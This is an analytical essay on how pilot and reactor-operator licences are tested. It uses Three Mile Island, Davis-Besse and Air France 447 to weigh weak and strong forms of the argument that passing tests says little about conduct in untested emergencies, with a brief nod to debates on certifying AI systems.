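# Licensed Crews in Emergencies They Were Not Trained For: Air France 447, Three Mile Island and the Limits of Certification by Testing

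## What a pilot's or reactor operator's licence tests

Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators, who work the controls in a reactor's control room, need a licence from a public authority. To get one, they pass written and simulator examinations that cover normal running and a range of emergencies. Two accidents have become the usual examples of how little such a licence may guarantee, because all the operators and pilots involved held valid ones. On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling water to a reactor that was losing coolant, and part of its core melted. On 1 June 2009, the pilots of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic and put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Recovery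 requires lowering the nose. The crew did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

Such cases support the argument that passing tests in familiar conditions is weak evidence of conduct in unfamiliar ones. People also make this argument when debating whether testing can certify an AI system. The strength of the argument depends first on what the tests contain.

### Airline pilots

In the EU, a beginner can train as a pilot on one continuous course. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *Appendix 1 Crediting of theoretical knowledge* requires at least 750 hours of theory and 195 hours of flying training, up to 55 of which can be in ground training devices. The student then takes two flight tests, one for a commercial licence and one for flying on instruments alone, and can go on to work as a co-pilot.

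That does not yet entitle anyone to fly a particular airliner. For that a pilot needs a type rating, the qualification for one aircraft type, which takes a further course and a skill test in a full-flight simulator. The skill test and the later periodic checks draw on one table of items. Some are compulsory:

- an engine failure during take-off, just after the last speed at which the pilot could have stopped
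- an abandoned take-off at lower speed
- an approach flown by hand with one engine dead
- a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) and a landing in the same state

The examiner adds at least three faults from a list of fifteen aircraft systems and at least three items from a list of nine emergencies, which include fire, smoke, loss of cabin pressure and a crew member collapsing. The candidate must generally stay within 100 feet of the target height and 5 knots of the target speed, though the limit for flying too fast is slightly looser when an engine is out. Candidates who fail up to five items repeat those items, and those who fail more repeat the whole test.

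Two entries in the table are relevant to Flight 447. The first is the pitot-static system, which measures air pressure to give the airspeed reading. It is one of the fifteen systems, so an examiner who picked three at random would test it in one check out of five. The second is recovery from a stall, including a stall near the aircraft's maximum altitude. The table marks this as compulsory in training but not in the test, so an examiner need not watch pilots do it. EASA also requires training schools that use a simulator for stalls to show that they have dealt with "negative transfer of training", in which practice teaches habits that are harmful in the real aircraft.

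After gaining a type rating, EU pilots face two proficiency checks by their airline and one line check every year, according to EASA's *AMC7 ORO.FC232 EBT programme assessment and training topics*. In a line check, an examiner watches the pilot work an ordinary flight. Britain has kept much the same scheme. Line checks there concern efficient work under normal conditions, while the other checks mainly prepare crews for abnormal and emergency procedures, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) *GM1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*. Simulator training should cover all major system failures and the associated procedures every three years, under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.230 Recurrent training and checking*.

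An EU airline may instead adopt evidence-based training, a recent reform that bases the topics on accident and flight data. Its pilots do at least two simulator modules a year and cover the topics in a three-year cycle. EASA notes that the full version of this scheme replaces both the airline's own proficiency check and the licence proficiency check.

The American system differs mainly in its details. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires regular training and checking on the specific aircraft by check pilots it has approved, according to its *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024). Under *§ 121.441*, reprinted by LegalFix, a captain must have passed a proficiency check within the past twelve months and either another check or an approved simulator course within the past six. *Appendix F to Part 121—Proficiency Check Requirements*, available from CustomsMobile,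 lists the required manoeuvres.

The FAA's guidance on running these checks, *Pilot Training and Checking* (2016), allows a check pilot to waive certain items for a pilot who is performing well. When a pilot fails an item, the check pilot may suspend the check, teach the item and then test it again.

### Reactor operators

In the United States the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses two grades: operators, who handle the controls, and senior operators, who also direct the others. The current rules are in NRC's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*. (The Three Mile Island operators had qualified under earlier ones.)

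The written examination takes a representative sample from fourteen subjects, such as reactor theory, core design, emergency systems, operating procedures and the physics of heat and fluids. Senior operators answer questions on seven more, including how to assess the state of the plant and choose the right procedure. The operating test samples thirteen further items, including reading instruments, responding to alarms, removing heat from the reactor and working as part of a team. It consists of a walk through the plant and, normally, a session in a simulator that copies the plant's own control room. Before either test, the applicant must have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's reactivity or power, in the plant or in such a simulator.

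The licence lasts six years, during which the operator goes through consecutive requalification programmes of up to two years each. Every programme includes a comprehensive written examination, and the operator must also pass an operating test every year. The NRC lists 27 manoeuvres and faults for these programmes. Where they apply to the plant, operators must perform twelve of them every year and the rest every two years. The annual list includes large and small coolant leaks, loss of electrical power and loss of the water supply to the steam generators. A plant's owner may replace the list with an NRC-approved programme based on a systematic analysis of the job. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts (or five twelve-hour ones) in a quarter must do 40 supervised hours before taking the controls again.

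### Listed situations and the rest

Both licences are mostly behavioural certification, which means approving a person or system because it behaved correctly in a sample of tests, without inspecting what produces the behaviour. But the NRC also wants applicants to show understanding, and EASA's examiners must verify that a pilot's theoretical knowledge has not lapsed. Answering a question is still behaviour, and people can memorise answers, but a good question about why a valve should stay open reveals more about an applicant's understanding than watching whether they close it. Both authorities also require the training itself, so a licence shows that its holder has completed a known course as well as passed the tests.

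The tested conditions, meaning the situations that training and examinations actually cover, are fairly predictable because they are standard. Any pilot taking an EU proficiency check in the simulator knows that an engine will fail on take-off, but not which three systems will go wrong. The examiner may choose between scenarios, and an American check pilot can also vary the weather or make it night. The timing and setting therefore change from check to check, but the situations tested stay much the same. Reactor examinations are further limited by what the simulator can reproduce. The NRC asks it to reproduce the "accident conditions to which the simulator has been designed to respond", and an instructor cannot set a fault that engineers have not modelled.

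Distribution shift is a change between the situations in which something was trained or tested and those it later meets. For example, someone might learn to drive in a dry summer and pass the test in August. In January, on an icy road, the driver brakes for a junction at the same distance that was acceptable in the test and slides across. The driver has not changed since August, but the roads have, and the test did not include ice. A situation outside the tested conditions, like this one, is called out-of-distribution.

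A type rating covers one type of aircraft, and a reactor operator's licence covers one named facility, because licensing authorities do not assume that someone competent at one set of controls will be fully competent at another.

An emergency is novel if its cause, combination of faults or presentation was absent from the crew's training. This definition covers three degrees of novelty, which place quite different demands on a crew.

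The mildest kind of untrained emergency is a changed presentation, in which a failure the crew has practised has different symptoms. Pilots rehearse an engine failing abruptly on take-off and swinging the nose to one side. If an engine instead loses thrust gradually in the cruise while the autopilot corrects the swing, they already have the knowledge they need, but they must recognise what is happening to use it.

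A crew may also face a new combination of familiar faults. About 21 of the NRC's 27 entries are faults or upsets rather than routine manoeuvres. They make 210 possible pairs and 1,330 possible sets of three, even ignoring the order in which they occur. Many of these combinations could never happen, but no programme could rehearse all those that could. The EU rules also do not require the three system faults in a check to overlap. A crew may know the right response to each fault and still have no practice in deciding which matters more, or in spotting that one is hiding another.

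The most severe case is an event that nobody had put on any list. The crew has no written procedure for it and probably could not have seen it in a simulator.

These degrees have no sharp boundaries because they depend on how broad the list's entries are. The single entry "Pitot/static system" covers both one blocked probe and several that freeze at once. Two people can therefore agree on every fact of an accident and still disagree about whether the crew had trained for it.

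### Skill and good will

Crews can fail in an emergency because they lack a skill or do not understand what is happening. They can also fail because they do not care to do their work properly, like a pilot who reports for duty drunk or an operator who signs for an inspection that never took place. The NRC treats these kinds of failure separately. Its examinations establish whether an applicant has "learned to operate a facility competently and safely", while other clauses forbid alcohol and illegal drugs and allow the NRC to revoke a licence for false statements or wilful violations.

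Tests are better at detecting a lack of skill than a lack of good will. Someone who lacks a skill cannot demonstrate it to an examiner, though they may pass through luck or narrow rehearsal. A skilled person who lacks good will can pass every check and behave differently once the examiner leaves. The crews at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 were trying to save the plant and the aircraft, and the pilots' own lives depended on it. Accidents like these are therefore evidence about skill and understanding, with very little bearing on good will.

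### The argument in two strengths

The argument from such accidents has four premises.

1. Pilots and operators obtain their licences by behaving correctly in a sample of tested conditions.
2. Crews sometimes meet situations outside those conditions.
3. Two people can behave alike in every tested condition and differently elsewhere, for instance because one understands the machine and the other has learned a routine for each item.
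4. The examiner sees the behaviour and not what produces it, and so cannot tell these two people apart.

The weak form of the conclusion is that someone who passes the certification tests may or may not cope in conditions the tests did not cover. The strong form is that passing is no evidence of how they will act in those conditions.

The strong form claims that people who pass are no more likely to cope with a novel emergency than people who fail. This does not follow from the four premises and would have to be added as a fifth. The weak form claims only that passing does not guarantee that someone will cope. If, to use invented figures, 80 per cent of those who pass would cope and 30 per cent of those who fail would, the weak form would be true but the strong form would be badly wrong.

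The licensing rules supply the first premise and partly support the fourth, although the questions that probe understanding weaken that support. The rules also show that the authorities reject the strong form in practice. When an American check pilot waives an item because the pilot has flown the others well, the check pilot is inferring how the pilot would perform on an item not observed that day. The inference is small because the waived item is itself familiar. The FAA goes further by asking pilots to show sound judgment "in those instances where specific instructions or checklist items are not published". This requires competence beyond the listed items, although the guidance specifies no particular situation in which to test it. A regulator's confidence in such inferences is not evidence that they are justified.

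A single accident is enough to establish the weak form if a licensed crew mishandled an emergency that lay outside its training and that a competent crew could have brought under control. If the crew had trained for the situation, the accident is instead evidence that a pass does not guarantee good conduct even inside the tested conditions. If even a competent crew could not have prevented the outcome, the accident shows nothing about the crew.

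The strong form is much harder to support from accidents, however many there are. It requires comparing people who passed with people who did not, and airlines and power companies let only those who passed take the controls.

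## Three Mile Island: what the operators had been examined on and what they met

Investigators at Three Mile Island could compare the operators' examination record with what operators did in the accident. By September 1980, auditors working for the US Congress had eight investigation reports to compare in GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980). The best known came from a commission that President Carter appointed under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. The commission published its findings in October 1979, with a staff study of how the plant's operators had trained and qualified.

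### Water, steam and the pressurizer

Three Mile Island had a pressurised-water reactor, in which two separate bodies of water carry the heat. The first, the coolant, picks up heat from the fuel as it flows through the core. It then passes through the steam generators, where it heats the second body of water through the walls of thousands of thin metal tubes. The second body of water boils, and the steam drives a turbine. Pumps then return the condensed steam to the steam generators as feedwater. If the feedwater stops, the coolant loses its normal means of giving up heat.

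The coolant leaves the core at about 320°C and must stay liquid to cool the fuel well. The system keeps it liquid by holding it at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which raises water's boiling point to about 340°C. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat, at about 6 per cent of full power at first and around 1 per cent some hours later. A core without water can therefore melt long after shutdown.

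A tall tank called the pressurizer, connected by a pipe to the coolant loop, sets the loop's pressure. It holds water with a cushion of steam above. When the coolant warms and expands, water rises into the tank and compresses the steam, which limits the change in pressure. If the tank fills with water, which operators call "going solid", the cushion is gone. Water hardly compresses, so a little extra heat or a running pump can then raise the pressure enough to force open safety valves or damage pipes.

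Operators also used the pressurizer's water level to judge how much water was in the reactor vessel, because the plant had no instrument that measured it. This inference is sound as long as the pressurizer is the only place in the system that contains steam, because any water in the pressurizer then means that the loops and the vessel are full.

A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened automatically to release steam if the pressure climbed too high. A block valve in the same line let operators shut off the flow if the relief valve failed to close.

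### The morning of 28 March 1979

Staff had been trying for about eleven hours to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. Shortly after 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped, probably because water had leaked into an air line that controlled valves in that equipment. The plant then responded as its designers had intended. The turbine shut down at once. The coolant heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened within seconds. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds into the event.

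At about thirteen seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had shut. The light showed only whether electric current was going to the device that opened the valve, so it could be off while the valve was still open.

The emergency feedwater pumps had also started automatically, but somebody had left the valves between them and the steam generators closed. An operator noticed the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them. The Kemeny commission judged that the delay had little effect on the outcome, although it added to the confusion in a control room where more than a hundred alarms had sounded.

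After about two minutes the falling pressure started the emergency pumps that inject water into the reactor. They delivered around 1,000 gallons a minute, more than enough to replace what was escaping. The operators could see the pressurizer level climbing. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two operators at the panels, shut off one pump and throttled the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. A history published by the NRC describes the remaining flow as "a trickle". From then on, the reactor lost water faster than the pumps replaced it.

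The level had misled the crew because steam was no longer only in the pressurizer, which could therefore fill while the system as a whole was emptying. The water in the loops was at roughly 304°C that morning, and water at that temperature begins to boil when the pressure falls to about 90 atmospheres, as it did around six minutes into the accident. Steam at that pressure takes up about fourteen times as much room as the water it came from, so pockets of steam in the loops pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer. The open valve at the top helped draw it in.

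The table sets this against conditions that the crew knew from their training.

| Condition | Pressure | Pressurizer level |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant warms and expands | rises | rises |
| Pumps inject too much water | rises | rises |
| Coolant escapes from a pipe in the loop | falls | falls |
| Steam escapes from the top of the pressurizer and the loops boil | falls | rises |

The four large pumps that drove coolant through the core began to shake because they were moving a mixture of water and steam. The crew shut down two of them at 5:14 a.m. and the other two at 5:41 to save them from damage. The operators expected the coolant to keep circulating by itself, because warm water rises and cool water sinks, but steam blocked its path. In the first hundred minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the coolant it could hold. The water level then dropped below the top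 of the fuel.

At 6:22 someone finally closed the block valve and stopped the leak. Frederick told the commission in one account that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and in another that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Closing the valve did not replace the lost water, and the operators took almost another hour to restore a strong flow from the emergency pumps. By then the core was beyond repair. Years later, engineers who got cameras and tools inside the vessel found that roughly half the core had melted.

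The commission concluded that the accident would have been little more than a nuisance to the plant's owner if the relief valve had closed, if the operators had noticed it was open, or if they had left the emergency pumps running.

### Why cutting the water back made sense to them

Frederick made a reasoned decision to throttle the pumps. He told the commission that the rapidly rising level had led him to think that the pumps were putting in too much water and that the system would soon go solid. Given that belief, reducing the flow was the correct action, and it would have been right in the situation shown in the second row of the table.

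The belief came from the training. The plant's procedures set an upper limit on the pressurizer level, and its instructors taught operators to avoid going solid (letting the pressurizer fill with water) in almost all circumstances. Jack Devanney says in *A Little Background*, a blog post on the accident, that operators of the 1970s heard this rule over and over. Citing the Rogovin report, a later inquiry for the NRC, he adds that the simulator stopped if a trainee let the pressurizer fill. An exercise that ends there teaches trainees that nothing worse than a full pressurizer can happen, and it leaves out what they should do next.

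The phrase "over and over" may be too strong. The drills that the Kemeny commission's staff described were short and covered the first actions after a fault, which left little time to rehearse a pressurizer slowly filling. But an operator can also learn a rule firmly from written limits and an instructor's warnings, and the crew followed this one during the accident, however often they had practised it.

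The rule against going solid was a good one, but it was meant to protect the pipes from a surge of pressure, and in this case the pressure was low and falling. Only an operator who knew why the rule existed could notice that the reason temporarily did not apply.

Other signs pointed to an open valve, but each could also be explained by normal operation. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot. One of the plant's emergency procedures listed a reading of 200°F (93°C) there as a sign that the valve was open, and the temperature reached 285°F. But a valve on that line had been leaking slightly for some time, so operators were used to high readings and discounted them. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, also knew that the relief valve had opened briefly at the start, so he expected the pipe to be warm.

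The control room also displayed the coolant's temperature and pressure, on separate instruments. Comparing these readings with a table of boiling points would have shown that the water in the loops was turning to steam, and so that the pressurizer level no longer showed how much water the reactor held. None of the operators made the comparison in the first hours. They very probably knew that water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops, but they were not in the habit of asking whether this was happening in a part of the system that, in their experience, never contained steam.

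### The examinations they had passed

The Kemeny commission found that the plant's training programme met the NRC's standard and that its candidates scored above the national average in the federal written examinations and operating tests. All four operators on shift had also served in the Navy's nuclear programme.

The commission had a much lower opinion of the standard itself. The NRC set no minimum education for operators and did not review training programmes in depth. Only the average mark counted, so an applicant could fail the sections on emergency procedures and emergency equipment and still get a licence by doing well in other sections. The written paper had no separate section on how heat and fluids behave until the NRC added one the following year. The commission's staff concluded that the examinations did not ensure that successful candidates understood the plant in depth.

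An operator could, for example, learn that falling pressure and a falling water level together mean a leak, and get full marks for writing that in the examination. Another operator might know that a leak lowers the pressure, that low pressure lets hot water boil, and that steam in the loops will push water elsewhere. If the question asked only for the symptoms of a leak, the second operator would earn no more marks than the first. The two would also act alike in the first three conditions in the table. In the fourth, the first operator would conclude from the memorised symptoms that there was no leak.

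Simulator training had similar limits. Operators trained in Lynchburg, Virginia, on a simulator owned by Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor. According to the staff study, the drills generally presented one failure at a time, and the instructor ended them once the trainees had taken the first correct actions. On 28 March the first minute went much like a drill. The crew recognised that the turbine and the reactor had shut down, announced it and carried out the standard steps, but their trouble began at the stage where an instructor would normally have ended the exercise.

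Even a conscientious instructor could not have staged the accident on the simulator, because its mathematical model could not represent pockets of steam outside the pressurizer. In the model, therefore, pressure and pressurizer level could not move in opposite directions as they did in the accident. An operator who concluded from this training that the two always move together was reasoning correctly from the evidence available.

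The accident is a clear example of distribution shift. In every exercise the crew had seen, the pressurizer level reliably showed how much water was in the reactor, because no exercise had included steam elsewhere in the system. More sessions in the same simulator would have strengthened the operators' trust in the gauge and could not have taught them when to stop trusting it.

How novel the emergency was depends on how it is described. Loss of coolant was a standard training topic, and the Lynchburg simulator could produce an ordinary one. The crew had never met a leak from the top of the pressurizer combined with a false indication that the valve was shut and a simultaneous loss of feedwater. It is probably more useful, though, to say that they mishandled a fault they had trained for, which appeared with unfamiliar symptoms, because the correct response in both cases was to add water. The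 crew were able to do this but did not recognise that it was needed, and when automatic pumps added water, they overrode them.

The above-average scores are also limited evidence, because they describe the plant's candidates as a group, and the four operators may have scored quite differently. Good results at the plant did not prevent a disastrous misreading, but that does not show that good candidates were no better than poor ones at avoiding one.

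### Operator error and the inquiries

Many people blamed the operators at first. Within weeks of the accident, the NRC's chairman and its director of reactor regulation had both publicly called human error a major cause, according to GAO's *NRC's Operator Licensing Program* (1979), an audit prompted partly by the accident. The NRC's inspectors reported in August 1979 that the plant's equipment, safety analyses and emergency procedures would have prevented the serious consequences if they had been allowed to work as planned. Babcock & Wilcox made a similar argument when the plant's owners later sued it.

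This view has a solid factual basis. The emergency pumps were running and had enough capacity, and the core would very probably have survived if nobody had touched them. The Kemeny commission accepted this, writing that the equipment was good enough that "except for human failures" the major accident "would have been a minor incident".

But the commission also criticised the managers who ran the plant, the company that designed it and supplied part of the training, and the NRC, which had approved the arrangements. It judged that the operators' training may have been adequate for normal operation but was "greatly deficient" as preparation for a serious accident. It also criticised the control room, where important instruments were hard to see and alarms for minor and serious faults went off together.

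The NRC paid for a second large inquiry, led by the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin and published in January 1980. Rogovin's group also found that the operators had made serious mistakes, and traced these to poor training, unclear procedures and badly designed instruments. It concluded overall that the main weaknesses in reactor safety lay in management, not hardware. Devanney, who is sharply critical of both inquiries, argues in *TMI Lessons* that they "tread very lightly when it comes to accountability", though he accepts that they are factual.

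GAO compared the eight investigations and found that most attributed the accident to a combination of faulty equipment, inadequate training, poor design and inadequate procedures. GAO added that the NRC had known about many of these deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

The inquiries therefore disagreed more about how to describe the events than about the events themselves. Frederick's decision was a mistake, and the core would not have melted without it. Whether it reflects badly on him in particular depends on what another licensed operator, with the same training and the same gauges, would have done. If most would have done the same, replacing the crew with others who had passed the same examination would have changed little. The examination scores give some support to that reading, since by the NRC's own measure the plant's operators were at least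 as good as those elsewhere. The length of the accident also supports it, since more senior staff came into the control room or joined by telephone as the morning went on, and nobody stopped the leak for over two hours.

"Operator error" covers two kinds of mistake, which have different implications for licensing. If an operator knows what to do and forgets, a stricter examiner might have noticed the carelessness. At Three Mile Island the operators did what they had learned to do, so a stricter examiner using the same questions and simulator would have passed them with even higher marks.

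### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper for the Kemeny commission, thought this focus on training missed the main point. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people design and run them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare, just as dying is normal although each person does it only once.

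Perrow's argument rests on two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack and no easy way to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to sort out unexpected problems. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so a failure can spread fast, but engineers can usually see where it began. A nuclear plant has both properties, so small faults can combine in a way that nobody has foreseen and do damage before anyone understands what is happening.

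Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading example. A blocked purifier, two closed valves, a stuck relief valve and a misleading indicator light were each minor faults, but they combined within seconds, and some hid others. Perrow objected strongly to calling the result operator error. One indication suggested too little water and another suggested too much, so the crew had to choose which danger to guard against. Their choice looked plainly wrong only afterwards, when investigators knew which indication to believe.

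Perrow also doubted the usual remedies. An extra safety device is one more part that can fail and interact with the rest, and the relief valve was itself a safety device. Training helps with combinations of failures that somebody has thought of, but a plant with thousands of valves, pumps and sensors will always have some that the training doesn't cover.

The main reply, made by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), is that this accident could have been foreseen. The industry had already had warnings, including a very similar event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and had failed to pass them on to the operators who needed them. Hopkins therefore saw an ordinary failure of management, of a kind that investigators also find behind accidents in much simpler systems. He also argued that Perrow's two properties are too loosely defined to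 measure, and that few accidents fit the theory.

Another group of researchers pointed to organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few disasters. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), described air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where crews train constantly, check one another's work and let the person closest to a problem act on it. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools' theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses, which he took as support for Perrow.

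The later history of American reactors counts against the more pessimistic part of Perrow's thesis. In a chapter title in *Normal Accidents*, Perrow predicted that more Three Mile Islands would come "soon", but no commercial power reactor in the United States had a core melt in the four decades after the book appeared. This record suggests that people's actions can change the risk, though it does not refute the claim that some risk will always remain, which few results could.

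Hopkins's argument seems stronger than Perrow's for this accident. A leak from the top of the pressurizer involves one stuck valve and some elementary physics, and engineers could have put it in a procedure, an examination and a simulator. After the accident, the NRC asked for simulator training with combinations of failures. Perrow's point still applies to the next accident, because a syllabus that adds the 1979 sequence may still omit a different combination.

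Hopkins's and Perrow's positions lead to different advice about certification. If Hopkins is right, a licensing authority that learns from warnings can start testing for many dangerous situations before they kill anyone. If Perrow is right, some situations will always remain untested, and licence holders will need a way to cope with them. Neither position justifies confidence in the 1979 licences, which covered neither this situation nor the understanding needed to deal with it.

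### A blind spot shared with the examiners

The accident supports the weak form of the argument. Licensed operators with good examination results mishandled a situation outside the conditions they had been tested on. They could have controlled it mostly by leaving the emergency pumps alone. The examinations had not shown whether their correct answers came from understanding where the water goes or from following a rule about a gauge.

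Even without a simulator, one written question might have done much to distinguish operators who understood the physics from those who relied on the rule: if the pressure is falling and the pressurizer level is rising, what is happening in the loops? Operators who understood the physics could have worked out the answer without having seen the event, while those who relied on the rule would probably have answered that the pumps were adding too much water.

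An examination question could have exposed the operators' misunderstanding, but someone had to think of asking it. The engineers who programmed the simulator had not provided for steam in the loops, the procedures did not describe its symptoms, and the examiners drew their questions from the same body of knowledge. The examination did not reveal the misunderstanding partly because it was based on the same picture of the plant. A high score measured how well a candidate had learned that picture, which was wrong on 28 March.

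## How other crews handled the same failures, and what was known beforehand

The examination scores at Three Mile Island suggest, but don't prove, that another licensed crew would have made the same mistake. Other crews faced the same failures as those at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, and their experience is better evidence. It also shows how much companies and authorities could have known beforehand.

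The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident authority BEA, asks of Flight 447, "if another crew were substituted for this one, would the same responses be obtained"? The airline should look at how it selects and supervises individuals if the failure was peculiar to these three pilots, but the training, the instruments or the procedures need to change if most crews would have done the same.

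### Thirteen flights without reliable airspeed

On Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the probes that sense airspeed and the autopilot disconnected. Within a minute the pilot flying had pulled the nose up far enough to stall the aircraft. The BEA studied thirteen other cases of unreliable airspeed (wrong or conflicting speed readings in the cockpit) on A330s and the closely related A340. Five airlines supplied recordings and crew reports, and four cases each came from Air France and Qatar Airways.

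The conditions were much like those of Flight 447. The aircraft were cruising in cloud between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, in light to strong turbulence. The autopilot disconnected every time. The flight controls also changed to a backup mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall, and on twelve of the flights the controls stayed in that mode until landing.

Airbus's procedure for this failure begins with memory items, which are emergency actions that crews must know by heart. The pilots switch off the autopilot, the automatic thrust and the flight directors, which are bars on the display that show where to point the nose. They then set a fixed thrust and a fixed nose angle, 5 degrees up in cruise. These settings keep the aircraft at a safe speed even if nobody can read the airspeed, and give the crew time to look up more exact ones.

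The investigators found no sign in the recordings that any of the thirteen crews had carried out the memory items or the rest of the procedure. The flight directors reappeared on the displays, so nobody had switched them off. The thrust often stayed locked at its old setting for longer than the procedure allowed, and nobody tried to set a pitch of 5 degrees.

Four crews did not identify the situation as unreliable airspeed. Two thought the sensors measuring the wing's angle to the air disagreed. Two considered the speeds "erroneous" rather than "unreliable", a mistake more about the name of a procedure than about the state of the aircraft.

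The stall warning sounded on nine of the thirteen flights. Turbulence can set it off in the cruise by briefly increasing the wing's angle to the air, and a distinct movement of the controls triggered it in only one case. All thirteen aircraft stayed within the flight envelope, the range of speeds and heights at which an aircraft can fly safely. Their height varied by about 1,000 feet at most, except when five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet.

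The BEA also compared crews' accounts of seventeen similar events. Two of these were among the thirteen, so the two studies cover 28 flights. The accounts help explain why crews seldom used the procedure. Some pilots had trouble choosing a procedure while so many warnings were appearing. Others were certain their airspeed readings were wrong, and thought a procedure for "unreliable" airspeed was meant for crews who only doubted theirs. Many noticed the stall warning and thought it inconsistent with everything else they could see.

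When Air France asked about the procedure in September 2008, Airbus replied that crews should follow it but needed the memory items (the emergency actions) only when safety was at risk, which in its view was not the case in the cruise. That reply excuses crews for omitting the memory items, but not for ignoring the rest of the procedure.

### Why those crews survived

An A330 in level cruise needs very little input from its pilots. The BEA simulated about the first fifty seconds of Flight 447's emergency without the pilot's stick inputs. The simulated aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed.

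The failure was also short. The longest continuous loss of a speed reading on the thirteen flights was three minutes and twenty seconds. On Flight 447, the blocked probes made each speed display unreliable for about a minute at most, so its crew had to wait no longer for correct readings than other crews had.

The procedure is meant to keep the nose angle and thrust steady until the readings return. Most of the thirteen crews did something close to this without using the procedure. By instinct or general training, they kept the nose where it had been in the cruise, or descended to gain a margin.

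The other crews also had some luck. Seven crews switched an autopilot back on during the event, in two cases when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. An autopilot that relies on a false low speed may move the controls in a way that is unsafe at the real speed.

A crew from the Brazilian airline TAM had a much rougher flight on 12 November 2003. At least two probes iced up at 36,000 feet. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them moving the stick to its limit. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down hard. For four minutes the people on board alternated between feeling almost twice their normal weight and being lifted out of their seats. The nose reached 13 degrees up, but the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

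The pilot flying Flight 447 also began by pulling the nose up. The TAM pilots pushed the nose down when they got a stall warning, but the Flight 447 pilot mostly kept pulling up after his.

The BEA only partly answered its question about a substitute crew. It thought that the autopilot disconnection would have surprised anyone, that other crews had failed to use the procedure just as Flight 447's had, and that others might well have ignored the first brief stall warning too. It found the first pull on the stick fairly easy to explain as a reaction to the shock. It listed several possible reasons why the pilot kept pulling but did not settle on one. No pilot on the other flights it described kept pulling in this way.

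Another crew would therefore probably have neglected the procedure too, and would probably still have landed safely in Paris. This means that the pilots' training had failed to teach them the prescribed response, but most had enough general skill to do without it. Both findings support the weak form of the argument, that passing the tests does not guarantee good conduct outside them. The other crews' survival does not support the strong form, but it cannot refute it without unlicensed crews for comparison.

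The sample is biased in several ways. The investigators included only flights with both a crew report and recordings, so they left out the TAM flight, for which they had no report. Crews who crash cannot file reports either, although a second lost airliner would almost certainly be known. Some milder events are probably missing too, since Air France searched its recordings after the accident and found six cases that its pilots had not reported through the safety system. Omitting rough flights makes crews look more capable than they were, while omitting uneventful ones makes them look less capable. Thirteen flights are also too few to establish a rate of failure. The finding about the procedure is more secure, because it would change only if many of the crews not studied had followed the procedure.

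### Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a nearly identical Babcock & Wilcox reactor, faced almost the same sequence of failures. The plant lost feedwater to a steam generator, and the relief valve on the pressurizer opened and stuck open. The NRC attributed the valve's failure to a relay missing from its control circuit. As the water in the loops boiled, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps.

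In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, the shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, writes that all five licensed operators involved either took part in the decision or went along with it. After about twenty minutes he realised what was wrong, and the crew closed the block valve. By then, according to the NRC, the pressure had fallen from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch (roughly 150 to 60 atmospheres). Even when the operators understood why the level was so high, the gauge reading and their training made them reluctant to restart the pumps.

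Derivan adds that Babcock & Wilcox ran its own certification examination for operators, and failed anyone who did not follow the rule against letting the pressurizer fill when controlling the pumps. If so, operators would have failed for taking the action that would have saved the core at Three Mile Island. Derivan has a stake in this account, because he is defending a decision he shared in, and he was writing more than 35 years later. But his plant came to no harm, so he has less to excuse than the operators at Three Mile Island had, and letters written at the time support his account of the training.

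The state of the plant made the mistake easier to survive. Devanney notes that Davis-Besse was new and raising its power for the first time. *Operational Reactor Safety*, Kadak's lecture for engineering students, gives its power as 9 per cent. The heat that fuel produces after shutdown depends on how hard and how long it has been running, so the core at Davis-Besse had less than a tenth as much heat to lose as the one at Three Mile Island, which had been near full power. The emergency feedwater pumps at Davis-Besse also started automatically, while at Three Mile Island closed valves blocked the emergency feedwater for eight minutes.

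The Davis-Besse core survived partly because the reactor was at low power, but also because the operators found the leak two hours sooner than the crew at Three Mile Island. At Three Mile Island the water still covered the fuel for about a hundred minutes, so a crew that closed the block valve after twenty minutes would have had over an hour to spare.

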